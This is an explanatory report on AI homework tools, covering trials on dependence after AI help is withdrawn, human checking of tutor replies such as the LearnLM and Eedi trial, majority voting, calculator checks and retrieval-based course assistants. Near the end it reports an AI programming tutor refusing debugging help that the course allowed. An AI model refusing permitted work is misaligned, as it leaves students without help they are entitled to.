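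### Taking the assistant away

Studies of gaming look at what students do while help is available. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after the help is removed. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

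In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems unaided. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and 11 practice problems. The third tested 201 people on SAT-style reading questions.

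Participants could press a button to skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as their measure of giving up. These are the results on the last three problems, after exclusions:

| Experiment | People | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
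| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. It also skipped more problems, by 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42 standard deviations, but the 0.10 difference could easily be due to chance.

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who were poor at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the loss in problems solved shrank by more than half. The evidence that people gave up more therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

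Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a choice not to try, independent of ability. But someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions may skip because a guess would gain them nothing. The control group had also had more practice. One of the three fraction problems in the test had appeared in the practice set, where the control group attempted it without help.

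In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, whereas those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and their choices clearly reflected differences between them. The few who ignored it solved 89%, while the control group, which also hadn't used AI, solved 77%.

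Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after participants lost the assistant. Some may simply have been annoyed. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If so, the feeling might wear off within the hour or grow with daily use, and they say their experiments cannot show which.

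The effect may not occur with other tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to performance just after participants lost an AI assistant, and a modest gain among less educated participants. However, the follow-up questions covered the task participants had just finished, not a new one.

### Weeks after the help stops

No published study seems to have taken AI away from students and then tracked their willingness to work alone for weeks. The closest is a memory study, Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, which randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, ScienceAlert reports. The test could not show whether the ChatGPT group would have struggled to learn something new unaided. Contractor and Reyes's students,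 by contrast, did slightly better with AI after a week.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. People's accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined from week to week, which could be a sign of growing dependence. But everyone in the study used AI, so boredom or harder questions could explain the decline. The Chinese exam data can't settle the question either, because the later adopters, who had smaller losses, were still using AI.

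Some evidence suggests that habits can change. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a study of loneliness rather than schoolwork, people who gave up AI for a time still reported using it less than a comparison group two weeks after they were free to return to it. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, is closer to homework. It describes software that recommends a better action when a student asks for help poorly. In a 2011 study with Koedinger, the three researchers found that students still sought help more sensibly in the month after the recommendations stopped.

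### What students fear

Many students believe that AI is damaging their thinking. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,214 students aged 12 to 29 in December 2025, according to MeriTalk SLG. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports that 62% of them used AI for homework, up from 48% in May, and 67% agreed that using it more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. In February, 54% had agreed, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026).

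The two percentages mean that at least 29% of students both used AI for homework and thought it harmful (62 + 67 − 100). Using AI despite thinking it harmful can be a sign of dependence, but it can also be a reasonable response to classmates who get better marks with it.

eSchool News (2026) reports on a survey in which male and female students were equally likely to use AI, but 75% of female students and 59% of male students thought it harmed critical thinking. The survey didn't test their thinking, and worry is a poor measure of harm. Unless AI affects male and female students very differently, something besides actual harm is shaping their answers. Adults were more worried than students in the College Board surveys that Education Week's *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students' Critical Thinking Skills* (2025) describes. In those surveys, 52% of students feared becoming too reliant on AI,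 while 89% of principals feared that students would depend on technology for basic tasks. Students can also worry too little, like the Turkish students who didn't notice that the chatbot had reduced their learning.

### The calculator comparison

A common reply is that people have always relied on tools. Many adults can no longer do long division on paper, and few suffer for it. They depend on calculators by the definition used here, so dependence is not always a harm worth preventing.

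The research on calculators is fairly reassuring too. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved students' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, when children are still learning arithmetic and sustained use seemed to hold average students back. Schools have since limited when students can use calculators. GCSE maths in England, for instance, allows them in two of its three papers.

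The comparison with calculators holds when a student hands over only the arithmetic in the cinema problem, but not when the chatbot also sets up the equation. A calculator also gives the right answer to whatever the user types, whereas a chatbot's reply may need checking by someone who could have done the work. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth having even when a machine can do the job, because a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. The case for calculators therefore supports letting students hand over skills they already have or will never need, and it hardly applies to a twelve-year-old writing a first essay.

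### What would establish lasting dependence

A trial could randomly assign students to do a term's homework with or without a chatbot, then take it away from everyone. Testing should start several days later, once any annoyance at losing the tool has passed, and continue for at least a couple of months. The trial would need to test more than the term's material:

| Measure after the chatbot has gone | If students only missed learning | If students became dependent |
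|---|---|---|
| Topics from that term | Lower scores until they catch up | Lower scores |
| Skills they had before the term | No loss | Possible loss |
| An unrelated new topic, taught without AI | Normal progress | Slower progress, or giving up sooner |
| The same measures two months later | Gap closes with practice | Gap remains |

The new topic is the most informative test, because neither group has had a chance to fall behind on it. It should not build on the term's work, or students with gaps in algebra, for example, would look dependent. To measure willingness to try, researchers could offer hard problems and record how long students worked before stopping. They would also need to check that students could do the easier steps, to avoid mistaking inability for unwillingness.

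Keeping teenagers off chatbots for two months would be the hardest part of such a study. Boarding schools that control students' devices might manage it. District bans such as New York's could provide a larger sample, but only if researchers knew which students had also stopped using AI at home, and those students would probably differ from those who hadn't.

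## Having people check the answers

A tutor reading the volunteer's answer to the cinema problem could have changed 24 to 16 in a few seconds. The student would never have seen the mistake if the tutor had corrected it first, but would already have handed in 24 if the correction had come a day later. The answer would count as human-verified in both cases, so a student who sees that label also needs to know who checked the answer and when.

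### Five ways to check

In the strictest arrangement, a person reads every reply and decides whether to send it to the student. The student has to wait for the checker, and someone has to pay for the checker's time. Checking costs much less per student when many students will read the same text. Khan Academy uses AI to help draft articles and sample questions for its courses. Its staff review every draft and often edit it heavily, but one review then serves everyone who takes the course. Photomath does something similar with textbook problems. According to Google's *Photomath Plus features & math areas*, maths experts write and proofread the solutions, "but even they can make mistakes", so students can report errors in the app or by email.

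With a badge added later, students get the answer at once, and a reviewer may then mark it as checked. This protects later readers but not the first. An answer without a badge is ambiguous, because a reviewer may have doubted it or never seen it. On Brainly, a wrong answer from another student can stay up until someone complains. Brainly's *Received an incorrect answer* tells students to click a flag, after which moderators remove the answer so that somebody else can try. This relies on a student noticing the error, which learners in the statistics study seldom reported doing.

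In a sampled audit, a company has someone check a random selection of replies. Checking 300 replies at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If all 300 are right, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its replies are wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That helps a school choose between tools, but it doesn't help a student who has already received a wrong reply outside the sample. Understood, an American nonprofit for people with learning and thinking differences, relies partly on users to flag poor answers from its AI assistant. Flags help staff find faults, but they can't give an error rate because users flag only mistakes they notice, so the flagged answers aren't a random sample.

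Many universities use course forums such as Piazza and Ed Discussion, where students answer each other's questions and the instructor can endorse a good answer. Because the instructor knows what the class has covered, they can reject a correct answer that uses a method the students haven't learned. They can also take down a full solution to a graded problem. But students may wait until after the weekend for an endorsement, and checking answers takes time the instructor could spend teaching.

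In the last arrangement, students can ask for a human tutor. Brainly sells live help in maths, physics, biology and chemistry through an "Ask an Expert" button, which appears only when a tutor is available. Most sessions take 10 minutes or less. In the cinema problem, a tutor may find out by asking questions that the student is struggling with 40 − *a*, not with the arithmetic. But a student who sees nothing wrong with an answer has no reason to ask for a tutor.

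| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Student's wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Any the checker spots, before the student reads them | Until someone has read the reply | A person's time on every reply |
| Badge added later | Any in the answers that reviewers get to | None for the answer, but the badge may never come | One check serves all later readers |
| Sampled audit | Those in the sample | None | Low, depending on the sample size |
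| Endorsement in a course forum | Wrong answers and unsuitable methods | Often hours or days | Teaching time |
| Human on request | Mostly those the student suspects | Minutes, if a tutor is free | A subscription or fee |

### What "verified" means on three sites

Brainly shows users several signs of an answer's quality, most of which come from other users. Brainly's *Rate an answer* explains that anyone can give an answer one to five stars. Once a question has two answers, the student who asked it can also name one of them "Brainliest". That student came to the site for help with the problem, so the award is weak evidence that the answer is right.

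Brainly's green check mark is supposed to mean more. Tech & Learning's *What is Brainly and How Can It Be Used to Teach?* attributes it to Brainly's subject experts, but an expert could be a teacher, a graduate or an experienced volunteer. Brainly invites users to report an "incorrect or improper expert verified answer", so it accepts that these answers can be wrong. It also stores answers from its paid live tutors under the heading "My verified answers". Here "verified" seems to mean that a tutor wrote the answer and nobody else checked it.

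Lucariello reported in 2023 that an AI guide called Ginny can answer questions that Brainly's users haven't answered. Brainly doesn't appear to have published a definition of its check mark or a rule on whether AI-written answers can receive it.

Quizlet's claim is clearer. Campus Technology's *Quizlet Explanations Walk Students Through Study Questions* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, describes Quizlet's textbook solutions as "written and verified by subject-matter experts". Quizlet still uses almost the same words, but it doesn't give the experts' qualifications or explain how they check each other. Quizlet's *AI to power new study experiences that enhance student learning* (2023) says "written by verified experts", which could mean that the company checked the experts' credentials but not their solutions.

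Quizlet has since added AI to these solutions. A student reading one may be able to press a button for an explanation of a step, an alternative explanation or a new practice problem. Chatbots normally write such text on demand. If Quizlet's AI does too, no expert will have read the text first, and Quizlet's promise about the solutions doesn't clearly cover it. A student could go from a checked solution of the cinema problem to an unchecked alternative on the same page. Quizlet also has a separate AI helper, Ask Quizlet, and promises that its explanations are "grounded in" what students are studying, but that doesn't mean an expert has checked them.

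Chegg has used the word "verified" for its library of past questions and answers. In 2023, it planned an AI assistant called CheggMate, trained on what Fortune called a "large corpus of verified Q&A". Even if every answer in that library were right, the assistant could make mistakes, because it writes new replies. Chegg describes its experts as "deeply credentialed and calibrated" and says it assesses their work rigorously. Like Brainly, it does not seem to have published a definition of "verified" that tells students whether a second expert checks each answer or whether AI can write the answers.

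None of the three companies appears to publish error rates for its checked answers either, so students have to trust the label. The safest interpretation is that a person with some knowledge of the subject wrote or looked at the answer.

### Fewer customers for paid experts

Chegg's job cuts show how hard it has become to run a business that pays people to answer homework questions. Lutz (2025) reported in *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* that the company was cutting 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. Chegg blamed the "new realities of AI" and a sharp drop in visitors from Google. Students had moved to free chatbots, and search engines had begun to show AI-written answers above the links to sites like Chegg's.

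Chegg has continued to shrink. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) puts Chegg's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $51.85 million, down 50.7% from a year earlier. Its homework service, Chegg Study, still has more than a million students, but Chegg now calls it a "legacy business" and uses the money from it to build up its courses in workplace skills.

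We can't tell from the layoffs how many experts stopped answering questions, because many of Chegg's experts have been freelancers, who wouldn't necessarily count as staff. Students may still value checking despite the layoffs. Chegg credits the accuracy of its services for keeping its remaining subscribers, and some of those who left may have stopped finding the site through Google. But a company with half the revenue has less to spend on reviewers, and a student can't tell from a badge whether the company has cut back on checking.

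In May 2026, Chegg began offering its experts and its library of solutions to companies that train and test AI models. Students may benefit if this makes chatbots more accurate, but no expert will have read the reply each student gets.

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The most detailed evidence on having people approve AI responses before they are sent comes from the trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 at five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi in their maths lessons. The trial's paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, describes it as exploratory.

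Each topic on Eedi began with a multiple-choice question. Pupils who got it wrong received help and then tried the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get pre-written hints specific to the wrong option they had chosen, and the other 74 to get help in an online chat. Each time a pupil in the chat group made a mistake, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor would reply alone or would check messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When checking drafts, they had to revise each one until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

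LearnLM had better information than most homework chatbots. Eedi supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM's instructions were to ask short guiding questions and not to give the answer.

This table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance:

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
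|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The first two results show that chatting to a tutor, with or without LearnLM, helped pupils correct a mistake much more often than a hint did. They are weaker evidence of learning, because pupils had just discussed the question and could rule out the option they had already tried.

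The next-topic question is a better test because pupils faced a new problem before getting any help with it. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM's sessions were better. This is encouraging, but the range includes zero, so the result doesn't establish an advantage.

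The comparison covers 704 sessions but only 74 pupils. It includes only sessions after which the pupil went on to the next topic the same day, which happened after about 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of sessions with a human tutor. If the pupils who went on differed slightly between the two groups, that could account for part of the gap. The advantage over hints, about 10 points, is more certain but may be slightly overstated. The researchers counted pupils who cancelled a chat before it started as having received a hint, and those pupils may be less inclined to work.

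Every pupil who used LearnLM had a teacher supervising it, so the trial compares a teacher using AI drafts with a teacher alone. It does not measure what the teacher added to the AI. Pupils might have done just as well with the unedited drafts, or much worse.

A follow-up study could test whether the tutors' edits help, without leaving children alone with a chatbot. Tutors would read and edit every draft as before. If a tutor marked the original as wrong or harmful, the platform would always send the edited version. Otherwise, it would choose at random between the edited version and the original. Comparing the pupils' next answers in these randomized cases would show whether the edits helped.

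### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They edited or rewrote the rest, typically changing 59 characters.

Of the 926 changes, 44.3% were about pace, 33.6% made a message clearer or fitted it better to the facts or context, and 19.5% were about tone. The researchers' main discussion focuses on pace and tone, although clarity was a more common reason than tone. Few of the clarity edits corrected false statements. In one clarity edit, the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with a plain question about how many students were in the class.

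All five tutors the researchers interviewed said that LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had had enough. One described a pupil who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM proposed to "dig a little deeper". Another said that some pupils got frustrated and lost interest in the question.

A tutor who lets a frustrated pupil move on may save the lesson, but may also remove the thinking that LearnLM's questions are meant to prompt. In one example, a pupil had chosen the right answer and LearnLM drafted a question about why it was right. The tutor deleted the question and gave the explanation instead. That might have been the right decision for that pupil, and a teacher is better placed than LearnLM to judge, but it means that human checking can bring the help closer to just giving the answer.

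Tutors also had information about the pupils that LearnLM lacked. It had no record of previous sessions, so it couldn't greet a pupil as someone the tutor had already helped twice that day. Some tutors removed emojis because they thought pupils found them fake. Pupils may also try harder when they believe a teacher is reading what they write. The trial can't test this, because pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session and LearnLM used a tutor's name. However, pupils had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI.

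Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. One, who had previously tried to identify each pupil's misconception herself, began asking pupils why they had chosen their answer.

An older system, Tutor CoPilot, left more of the writing to people. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tested it in 2024 with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American school pupils. Tutors could ask an AI for suggestions during an online session, then use, change or ignore them. Pupils whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the system also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. That trial had no group taught by AI alone either.

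### Errors that nobody recorded

The most reassuring result of the LearnLM trial is the reported error rate of five in 3,617 drafts. In most of the five, LearnLM failed to follow the conversation. In one, a pupil had called an event with a probability of 0.9 "impossible", and LearnLM replied as if the pupil had said "certain". In another, it asked for three numbers when there were two. It also put a word in Chinese characters into an English sentence.

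But the five errors came from a review of only the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. The total of 3,617 also includes 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, and any errors they missed in those drafts went to pupils without being counted.

The trial can't show how good the tutors were at catching LearnLM's mistakes, but LearnLM was probably very accurate in this setting. If the tutors caught half of its errors, it made about 10, and five reached pupils. If they caught only 15%, the rate at which the statistics learners reported errors, it made about 33, or just under 1% of drafts. Qualified maths teachers should catch much more than 15%.

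People are worse at finding things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30%. This may be one reason why Deutsch and Oca's engineering students did so well at rejecting wrong solutions, since half of the solutions they saw were wrong. A tutor who has approved 200 good drafts in a row will find it harder to spot a bad one.

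Even expert checkers can be swayed by a suggestion. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% with a correct suggestion to about 45% with a wrong one. Reading an X-ray takes much more judgement than finding the highest common factor of 6 and 9, so maths tutors would probably resist a wrong suggestion better. Giving feedback on a history essay may be closer to the radiologists' task.

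The LearnLM trial had some of the conditions that can lead tutors to approve drafts too readily. The drafts were nearly always good, and tutors liked them more as the weeks went on. One said she had become "disappointed" when a session came without AI suggestions. The researchers report a single approval rate for the whole seven weeks, which doesn't show whether tutors approved more drafts as they got used to LearnLM.

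Airports deal with this problem by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A tutoring company could plant wrong drafts in the same way and stop any that a tutor approved from reaching students. If tutors caught 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, then five recorded real errors would suggest a true total of about seven (5 ÷ 0.75). The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, since obvious blunders would make the tutors look more careful than they are.

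### What it costs to find an error

One recorded error in 3,617 ÷ 5 drafts is one in about 723. If a tutor takes 20 seconds to read a draft, finding each error takes about four hours. This table compares that with two higher error rates, using the average of £35.29 an hour that the researchers give for online tutors in the UK. It assumes that the tutor catches every error:

| Share of drafts with an error | Drafts read per error | Time per error | Cost per error |
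|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | about 7 minutes | £4 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 minutes | £20 |
| 0.14% (recorded in the trial) | 723 | 4 hours | £142 |

The 20 seconds is an assumption, and practised tutors may be quicker. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors chatted with six colleagues who played students, starting a new session every minute until the tutor could not cope. The supervising tutors handled about 41 sessions an hour. At around eight messages per session, that is roughly 11 seconds per message. This pace would cut the four hours to a little over two. A tutor who missed half the errors would need twice as long to find each one.

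Paying £142 to stop LearnLM from misquoting a pupil is poor value if the checking achieves nothing else. The same checking could find an error within minutes in a chatbot that makes more mistakes, such as the Wollongong law chatbot. An error also matters more when many people will read it. Fortune used AI to draft its report on Chegg's layoffs and had an editor check it before publication. The cost of that check is small when spread across thousands of readers, whereas the full cost of checking a chatbot's reply goes towards helping one student.

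The calculation changes considerably if edits for pace are included. Tutors made such edits about 410 times, or in one of every nine drafts. At 20 seconds a draft, that is one edit every three minutes. If these edits kept pupils working who would otherwise have given up, which the follow-up trial would have to show, the supervision may have been worth paying for even if the AI had never made a factual error.

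The simulation also gives a rough estimate of the total cost per session. Tutors handled 3.5 conversations at a time when supervising LearnLM, compared with 2.3 when working alone. Supervised sessions took longer on average, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, but tutors completed more of them an hour, so the total cost of each fell from about £1.00 to 86p. These figures assume that students arrive without a break, and come from a single informal test with adults playing the students.

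Almost all of the 86p was the tutor's pay. The AI cost about a third of a penny per session, so removing the tutor would make each session more than 200 times cheaper. Any company that charges for checked answers has to compete with unchecked AI at that lower price, as Chegg found.

### Copying a checked answer

A checked answer is as easy to copy as an unchecked one, so Brainly's honour code bans users from copying its answers into tests, essays and other schoolwork, and from asking for a completed essay. Brainly monitors posts and investigates reports, with penalties that range from deleting content to closing accounts. These measures can catch someone who posts an exam question, but they are little use against a student who copies out an existing answer by hand, because on the site that student looks the same as one who reads the answer to understand it.

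In the LearnLM trial, LearnLM had instructions to withhold solutions and teachers were responsible for what it sent, so pupils couldn't simply copy an answer. A person who checks replies on a homework site could do something similar by asking what the student has tried before approving a full solution. That would take longer than just checking the solution, and the student might not welcome it. Brainly lets students rate their live tutors and passes the ratings on to the tutors. A tutor who spends ten minutes asking questions may get a worse rating than one who supplies the answer in two minutes.

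## Automatic checks and links to textbooks

Having a person read every reply costs far more than generating it with AI, so developers also use automatic checks. The software can run the question through the model again, do the calculation separately, or link the reply to a textbook page the student can look up.

### Asking the same question ten times

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve the same problem differently each time. In repeated sampling, the software sends the cinema problem to the model ten times in separate conversations, finds the final number in each reply, and shows the student a reply with the most common number. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the method raised accuracy on a standard set of school word problems by 17.9 percentage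 points.

Suppose a weak model gives the right answer, 16, in only 40% of its replies. If its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong numbers, each of those appears about once in ten replies and 16 appears about four times, so 16 usually wins. But if the model tends to misread the question and all its mistakes are 24, then 24 usually wins. These are the chances that the vote produces 16, with ties settled at random:

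| Replies | Mistakes spread over six numbers | Mistakes all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99% | 2% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but voting nearly doubles its success in one and cuts it by a third in the other. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that extra votes can't help on a question where something the voters share makes them all more likely to be wrong than right.

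Repeated sampling also needs answers that software can count. Software can't tally ten comments on an essay or ten different hints. Even when ten replies all end in 16, their working may differ, and some of it may be faulty. The method is therefore better suited to a tool that gives students solutions than to a tutor that withholds them.

### Early ChatGPT's maths solutions

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tried the method on the version of ChatGPT from December 2022. They gave it textbook problems and had six undergraduates check the worked solutions:

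| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one reply | Wrong with the commonest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

ChatGPT began with similar error rates in statistics and elementary algebra, so its wrong answers must have matched each other more often in statistics. The statistics problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, which people often confuse, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up the same confusion. There were only 24 problems, though, so 13% is about three mistakes.

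Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether people learned from the solutions. They paid 274 adults to answer three questions, work through five practice problems and then answer the same three questions again. During practice, some could read ChatGPT's worked solutions, others could read hints written by undergraduates with tutoring experience, and a control group could see only the final answers. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 12 with the human hints and 2 with the answers alone.

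The gap between ChatGPT and the human tutors could easily be due to chance. The ChatGPT group started at 44% and finished at 61%, while the human tutors' group started at 53% and finished at 65%. The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because the researchers didn't run an equivalence test like the one in *StudentBench*. They also excluded 120 of the 394 people who signed up, mostly for never attempting one of the tests. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* points out that the participants were adults paid to do maths, and that struggling children may be harder to keep at a computer.

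The experiment doesn't show how well people learn from solutions chosen by vote, because Bhandari had checked a single reply to each problem by hand and dropped every problem with a faulty solution. Checking took about 38 seconds per solution, or 47 minutes for the whole set. A company with a fixed set of problems can do the same, and one careful check should leave fewer errors than the vote left in statistics. Repeated sampling is more useful for questions that no one at the company has seen before.

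### Newer models repeat their mistakes

Many current models reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in the same models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On a set of 500 maths problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons.

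Reasoning models also make fewer mistakes, so voting has fewer to correct. On the same maths problems, taking the most common of eight replies raised the accuracy of reasoning models by an average of 1.1 percentage points, from about 95%. Other models gained 3.5 points from a lower start. In both cases, voting removed about a quarter of the errors, which is far from the near-perfect algebra scores of 2024. Voting could not have helped on the two mechanics questions that GPT-5.1 always got wrong in Deutsch and Oca's test.

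*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting among a model's answers made small models less accurate on most of the difficult science problems tested. Students who use free tools are more likely to get a small model, though few of them have homework that hard.

Comparing answers from different companies' chatbots can miss errors, because the chatbots can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one was right. If ChatGPT and Gemini agree, a student has some extra evidence for the answer, but less than two independent opinions would give.

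### Calculators, algebra software and stored solutions

A chatbot can write an equation and pass it to a calculator or an algebra program, which follows fixed rules and solves it exactly. This prevents slips like 4*a* = 68 in the cinema problem, but it does not test whether the equation fits the question. If the chatbot swaps the two prices and writes 5*a* + 9(40 − *a*) = 264, the program will correctly solve this as *a* = 24. Substituting 24 back into the equation will not reveal the mistake, because the check uses the same swapped prices.

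A program's result can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues" (wrong answers corrected) and "regressions" (correct answers made wrong) separately when it tests extra checks, including programs, against a simple majority vote. An overall accuracy figure does not show the regressions, which matter to students who would otherwise have received the right answer.

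Older tutoring programs go further than a calculator because they generate the problem, the steps and the answer together. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) used one for college algebra to mark five OpenAI models on 110 problems. GPT-4o got 97% of the final answers right. The researchers asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with the program's, and it misjudged 25 of them, sometimes because it marked 2/4 and 0.5 as different. Algebra software would have got that comparison right by subtracting one number from the other and getting zero.

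Checking final answers leaves most of a tutor's messages unchecked. When the researchers' evaluators posed as students and asked the same five models for guidance, only 56.6% of the conversations were free of errors, compared with 85.5% of the final answers. The older program can check only the kinds of problem its designers built into it, and students will photograph other kinds too.

A teacher's stored solutions can cover any task the teacher sets, and they supplied the correct answers for Bastani and colleagues' tutor in Turkey. They work best when the student's answer matches the stored one. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an AI model with template solutions gave feedback on answers to statistics exam tasks, and about 7% of the feedback contained errors. The rate was about 11% for wrong answers and under 3% for correct ones. In one case, the model rejected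 an answer because the template gave it as "30 cents", although the task had not specified a unit. The model also told students they were wrong when they had correctly started from an intermediate value that the task allowed them to use. Srivatsa and colleagues likewise found with word problems that a model with access to the solution may still fail to follow a student's route to it.

### Answering from the course material

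A calculator can't check the answers to many homework questions. For these, a tool can search a textbook or lecture notes and base its reply on what it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Jill Watson, a teaching assistant that Georgia Tech has used in its online courses since 2016, now works this way. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. For example, a statistics student who has been asking about mutually exclusive events, which can't both happen, might type "can they be independent too?"

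1. Before the course starts, the software cuts the course documents into overlapping passages of roughly 100 words. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists.
2. When the question arrives, ChatGPT rewrites it to make sense on its own: "Can mutually exclusive events be independent?"
3. The software turns the question into numbers too and picks the 20 closest passages.
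4. ChatGPT gets the best five, with instructions to use nothing else, to cite the document and page, and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. If it finds no answer, it gets the next five.
5. A separate request asks ChatGPT whether the passages support the reply. If they don't, the student sees a warning that confidence is low and that they should check the answer.

The search may find the wrong passage, such as one about the "independent variable" in an experiment, because the wording is similar. It may also find the right pages, but without enough information to answer the question. If the notes define "mutually exclusive" and "independent" without saying whether events can be both, ChatGPT may add its own claim that mutually exclusive events are always independent. That is false, because if one happens, the other can't. The reply could still cite the page with the definitions,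 and a student who clicks on the link would have to read closely to notice that the claim isn't there. The support check should catch this, but it relies on the same model that made the mistake.

If the notes contain nothing relevant, the tool should tell the student. This is the safest response, but a student with homework due may then ask an ordinary chatbot. A tool can also be too cautious. *EduGuard* (2026) examined 110 errors by a programming tutor and found that some were refusals to give debugging help that the course allowed, though the most common cause of error was incomplete passages. The tutor also had trouble when students wrote Bangla in Latin letters and the course material used English terms.

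Some tools also show a score for how well a passage matches the question. A student who sees a high score beside a reply could easily mistake it for the chance that the answer is right. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a tutor whose designers had to make clear that the score doesn't measure this.

### How two course assistants performed

Taneja and colleagues tested Jill Watson on 150 questions that four students had written about an AI course, including some that the course material could not answer. Jill Watson's answers passed 76.7% of the time, compared with 31.3% for OpenAI's own tool for answering from documents, although both used GPT-3.5. The quality of the search and the instructions can therefore matter a lot. The graders judged two of Jill Watson's failures to be potentially harmful, compared with 17 for OpenAI's tool. They suspected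 poor retrieval in 20 of Jill Watson's 35 failures. A stronger model would probably write better replies from the same passages, but it can't use a passage that the search has missed.

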